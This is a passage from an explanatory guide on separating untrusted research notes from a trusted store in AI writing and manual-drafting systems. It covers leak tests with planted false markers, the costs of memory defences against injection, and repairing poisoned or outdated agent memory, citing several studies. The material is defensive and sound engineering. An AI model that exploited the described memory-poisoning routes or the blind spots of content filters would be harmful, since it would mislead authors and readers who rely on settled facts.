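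How much checking an automatic promotion needs then depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the author could undo it. Undoing a mistake gets harder with time. The author can delete the pole in a second on the day it enters the canon, but not once three chapters depend on it or the book is in print. Entries that nobody has read should therefore keep a "provisional" mark, and the author should review them before publication.

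| Proposed change | Who can settle it | Cost of an error | How easy to undo | What to automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links, tags and index entries | Anyone, since no fact changes | Low | Easy | Everything, with a log |
| A note in the research store that a passage supports a claim | Anyone who can read the passage | Low | Easy | Everything, if the quotation matches and two different models agree |
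| A minor canon detail, such as the lamplighter's pole | The author | Low | Easy until later chapters use it | Approval under a narrow rule the author has set, marked provisional |
| A rule of the fictional world, such as gas lamps until 1890 | The author | High for the plot | Hard | Only the proposal and a list of affected chapters |
| A public fact in an online help page, such as the date a regulation took effect | A competent editor, from the official source | Moderate | Easy online | Approval when the official text matches and two different models agree, with a person checking a sample |
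| An approved figure copied into the manual | The engineer, who has already approved it | High | Hard after printing | An exact copy by a program, with no rewriting by a model |
| A new or changed safety figure | The engineer | Severe | Hard after printing | Only the search for evidence |
| Anything that contradicts a trusted entry | Whoever settled that entry | Unknown until somebody looks | Varies | Only the report of the conflict |

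## Testing the separation and repairing a contaminated store

Mistakes in these arrangements are usually silent, so the builder has to look for leaks deliberately, preferably on a copy of the stores.

### Two rates to measure

To test for leaks, the builder writes a few dozen false statements, puts them on private web pages, and has the web tool save them in the research store like any other finding. One of these markers might be that London lamplighters kept tame jackdaws, which is harmless and easy to recognise even if the model rewords it. The electric lamps would make a poor marker, because the model might mention them without a leak. A marker also has to be believable, because the model might leave out an absurd claim, such as lamplighters having wings, even if it had leaked. For the manual, a limit of 7.35 bar would work, as long as no real document contains that figure.

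About half the markers should contradict the trusted store, and the rest should concern things it doesn't cover. A test with only contradictions would overstate how well the system keeps the two separate, because Motwani's models used untrusted notes only when they had no trusted ones.

The author then works normally for a while, which should include planning, drafting, session summaries and imports. Afterwards, a program searches the stores and drafts for the markers, and a person reads the drafts to catch reworded ones. A marker has leaked if it appears in a draft without a flag, or if it appears without approval in the trusted store or anything else the system loads as settled. If a reviewer approved a marker for the manual, the builder should count that separately as a review error. Approving one for the novel may not be an error, since the author is free to adopt the detail about jackdaws.

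The second test uses real findings. Before each session, the author lists what the scene needs from the research store, such as the lamplighter's pole. The builder then checks whether each item reached the model that wrote the draft.

leak rate = markers that leaked / markers that a model or script read

wrongful exclusion rate = needed findings withheld / needed findings

The leak rate leaves out markers that nothing ever read, because they had no chance to leak.

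In a hypothetical test, the builder plants 40 markers, the system reads 32 of them, and the sessions need 30 real findings. The builder then repeats the test with an extra model that removes doubtful findings before drafting.

| | Original system | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| Markers leaked | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Needed findings withheld | 6 of 30 (20%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

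The filter prevents three leaks but withholds nine additional useful findings. That does a novelist more harm than good, because she can delete a leaked detail, such as a jackdaw, in seconds. Some leaks also matter more than others. If three of the original four were unflagged sentences in drafts and one was in a chapter record that later sessions load as settled, the builder should fix the chapter record first, whatever the overall leak rate.

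Because these samples are small, the true rate behind 4 leaks in 32 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 29 per cent. Even no leaks in 32 would be compatible with a rate as high as about 9 per cent, so a test that finds no leaks doesn't prove that there are none.

### What protection costs when nothing is wrong

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences for an agent's memory in ordinary use. The test used 255 questions and five long, attack-free conversations, and ran each condition three times.

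| Defence | How it works | How often it fired | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Blocks known injection phrases | Never | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks text that didn't come from the user | Never | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each incoming message | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Reranker | A model judges each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
| All four together | | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

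None of the defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, although a drop of a few points could have gone undetected. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of the questions. In a blind audit of 50 withheld memories, only 2 had been withheld for good reason. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only 3 times.

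A builder who judged the system by its answers would therefore have missed most of what the reranker withheld. The same would happen with a novel, because a scene can read well without the lamplighter's pole, so the exclusion test counts findings rather than relying on the quality of the draft. Bhowmik's reranker saw each memory without the question or the conversation it came from. Supplying both might reduce its mistakes, but nobody has tested that yet.

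The finding that the provenance check had no downside is weak evidence of how it would affect a writing system. The conversations didn't record where messages came from, so every message was treated as the user's and the check could never trigger. It would trigger often in a novelist's system, where much of the useful material comes from the web.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but Bhowmik later traced 2.9 of those points to a change of model between the two conditions. A builder who compares two set-ups should use the same model for both. They should also run each set-up several times, because on one conversation the two defences that never fired still appeared to raise accuracy by 6 and 9 points.

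### Keeping the reasons for a fact

Deleting a false fact from the trusted store isn't enough to repair the damage. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) points out that once an agent has read a record, the record's content spreads into summaries and plans, which stay unchanged when the record is deleted.

Those traces can be found with a method that predates language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) summarises the method, developed at MIT, in which a program attaches a justification to each fact, such as the other beliefs that support it. When a belief changes, the program rechecks whether everything that depends on it still has support. The parent links in a provenance record can serve as justifications of this kind.

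Doyle also allowed a belief to depend on the absence of another. A novelist might have Ned work every night because nothing in the canon mentions a strike. If a strike later becomes canon, the novelist needs to recheck Ned's working nights, but a list of parents wouldn't reveal this because the strike wasn't canon when the novelist made the decision. The novelist has to record such an assumption in words.

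Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how much it helps an AI agent to record the reasons for its verdicts. In their simulations, an agent published items such as software packages and remembered which ones had passed a check. Later, someone mentioned that a signing key was no longer valid, without naming the packages that depended on it. An agent that stored its memories as separate facts published 62 per cent of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The researchers' system, Tether, records what each verdict depends on and marks the verdict as unsettled when any of those things fails. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3 per cent of the unsafe items and made 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that rechecked everything.

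Dependencies have to be recorded at the right time. When they came up in different sessions from the verdicts, Tether missed some of them, and the agent published between 9 and 22 per cent of the unsafe items. An agent that could see the entire store of separate facts still published 25 per cent, so showing the model more text did not replace the need to record dependencies.

Searching for similar entries doesn't work well either, because similar entries may not depend on each other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested their system with decoys that resembled the outdated fact but didn't depend on it. The system left the decoys alone because it followed recorded links. The test supplied those links, so it doesn't show how reliably a system could record them. Without following the links, errors in the final answers rose only from 3 to 11 in 300, which could be chance.

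### Repairing the pump manual

Suppose the engineer approved a limit of 90 °C for the pump's shaft seal, and the data sheet behind it turns out to describe the previous version of the pump. Two other trusted entries and three chapters now rest on that figure. The repair has five steps:

1. Identify the source. The promotion log leads to the data sheet, and the engineer checks what else came from it.
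2. Find everything derived from the false entry by following the parent links forward, including summaries, saved plans and search indexes.
3. Withdraw all of it before repairing any of it.
4. Recheck the text that relied on it.
5. Restore whatever has independent support.

| Item | Recorded support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seal limit, 90 °C | Data sheet for the previous pump | Replaced by 70 °C, from the correct data sheet |
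| Maximum water temperature, 85 °C | Seal limit, less a margin of 5 °C | Recalculated as 65 °C and approved |
| Seal replacement every 24 months | Seal limit; endurance test of the current pump | Restored on the strength of the test |
| Chapter 2, installation | Maximum water temperature | Instructions for heating systems rewritten |
| Chapter 4, operation | Maximum water temperature | Warning changed to 65 °C |
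| Chapter 6, maintenance | Replacement interval | Interval kept, one sentence removed |

The replacement interval survives because it has a second justification, provided that the laboratory didn't take its test temperature from the wrong data sheet.

The sentence removed from chapter 6 recommended flushing the pump with water at 80 °C. It had no recorded link to the seal limit, so the engineer found it only by reading the chapter. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a similar repair method, acknowledges that the system can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded.

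The third step matters because repairs take time. If the engineer corrected the seal limit but left the other entries for later, the model could meanwhile draft a new page from the 85 °C entry. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order, withdrawing every affected item first and releasing only repaired versions that pass a check. With complete provenance records, this reduced exposure to invalid memories to zero, compared with 70 to 94 per cent in systems that didn't follow the links.

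A withdrawn entry also has to be hidden from the model. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory systems an old policy marked as revoked and the policy that replaced it. Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its usual filter switched off returned both policies and ranked the old one first every time. Agents acted on the old policy in 43 per cent of trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37 per cent, because nothing in the text showed which policy was the old one. When a filter removed revoked records before the agent read anything, the unsafe actions stopped.

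The engineer can't withdraw some copies, such as a printed manual in a customer's cellar. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that any claim of recovery specify which derived items have been repaired and tested, which are inaccessible, and what remains uncertain. For the pump, that record should list the print runs that contain the wrong temperature.

### Scoring a repair

Measurements of recovery are rare, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes. One of the few comes from Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, which describes a common format for agent memory. Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The entries belonged to five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. The score for each method was:

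recovery score = (2 × *E* × *U* / (*E* + *U*)) × *R*

*E* is the share of planted entries that the method eradicated, *U* is the share of usefulness that the store retained, and *R* measures how well the removed material stayed away. All three run from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is low if either is low. Wiping the whole store gives *E* = 1 and *U* = 0, and doing nothing gives the reverse. In both cases an ordinary average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0. Multiplying by *R* lowers the score if the false material comes back, for example from a summary. For example, if *E* is 0.8, *U* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.75, the score is about 0.64.

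Removing entries that came from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64. Detecting contaminated entries by their content scored only 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The detectors looked for injected commands and leaked secrets, so, like Karunanidhi's filter, they found little to flag in a plausible false statement. Munirathinam built both the cleaning tool and the benchmark, so the exact scores need independent confirmation, but the gap between the two methods is very large.

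In the entangled entries, the harmful text was part of a legitimate memory from a trusted source, so no automatic method could remove these entries without destroying something useful. Munirathinam's tool sets them aside for a person to review. Storing one claim per entry should make such cases rarer in a writing system, because the engineer can then remove the wrong claim and keep the right one.

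When a program removes entries by source, it should start from the particular page or import that caused the problem. Deleting everything that came from the web would remove the unwanted lamps from the novelist's canon, but it would also remove the lamplighter's pole, which the author approved.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is less reliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. When harmful content had entered the memory, the agent removed or neutralised it and kept all the required good memories in only 56 per cent of cases.

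### Facts that go out of date

A trusted fact can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. If the company replaces the pump's rubber seal with a ceramic one, the engineer will update the entry for the seal but may forget the greasing instructions that depend on it.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether AI models notice such consequences. Each of their 400 scenarios contains an early statement and a later one that makes it outdated without saying so. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models and memory systems they tested, gave these shares of correct answers:

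| Question | The same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that wrongly assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request affected by the change | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2 per cent. Newer models probably do better, but a model may still correctly say that the pump has a ceramic seal when asked directly, then write greasing instructions for the rubber seal when a technical writer requests them. The builder can adapt all three questions to the manual and ask them after every change to the specification.

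Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMEM, that determines which old entries still hold when new information arrives, instead of leaving this to the model that answers. With the same small model, the average rose from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests it still scored only 32 to 43 per cent, so the system can detect that a fact is outdated and still fail to apply the change.

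For a trusted store, a model can prepare the list of affected entries for the engineer. *TRACE* (2026) describes a suitable division of work, in which one step flags any statement that might be outdated and another checks each against the original evidence. An entry isn't affected merely because it shares a topic with the change. A change of seal affects the greasing instructions but probably not the advice to store spare seals away from sunlight, unless the advice was given because rubber ages in the light.

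Outdated entries, like expired findings, should stay on file. The previous pump's limit of 8 bar is still correct for people who own that pump, and the company may need to reprint its manual. An entry that is valid only until a certain date should include that date. Chen and colleagues introduce MemSecBench with an example in which an agent saves a payment instruction but not its end date of 30 June, then sends money to an obsolete account in July.

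### What readers have already seen

An author can change an unpublished canon as often as resources for rewriting allow. Publication makes this harder, because readers remember what they have read. For text adventures in which a model keeps a hidden plan of the world, *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* (Gwern, 2026) proposes that the model periodically discard this plan and invent a new one that better explains what the player has seen. What the player has observed stays fixed, hidden facts with visible consequences are hard to change, and hidden facts that nothing has used yet are easy to change.

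The limit is clearest in a mystery game, where changing the culprit after the player has examined the clues denies them a fair chance to solve it. Gwern offers the idea as worth trying and reports no tests of it, but the distinction applies equally to a serialised novel.

Suppose the electric lamps slipped into chapter four and readers have already seen it. They will remember the white light on the river even if the author withdraws the canon entry. The author can correct the chapter in a later edition and accept some confusion until then, or make the lamps canon and explain them. Explaining them is easy if the author can use something readers haven't seen, such as an engineer who paid for a week's trial and then went bankrupt. It is harder if a later published chapter depends on the Embankment having been dark that night, especially if the darkness is why nobody recognised a murderer.

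For each canon entry, the system can record the first published chapter that relies on it. When the author considers a change, it can separate the chapters that only need rewriting from those that readers already know.

The more people who have read the wrong temperature in the pump manual, the more reason the company has to correct it quickly. The company has to replace the online page, tell its dealers, and notify the customers who may be running 85 °C water through a seal made for 70 °C.
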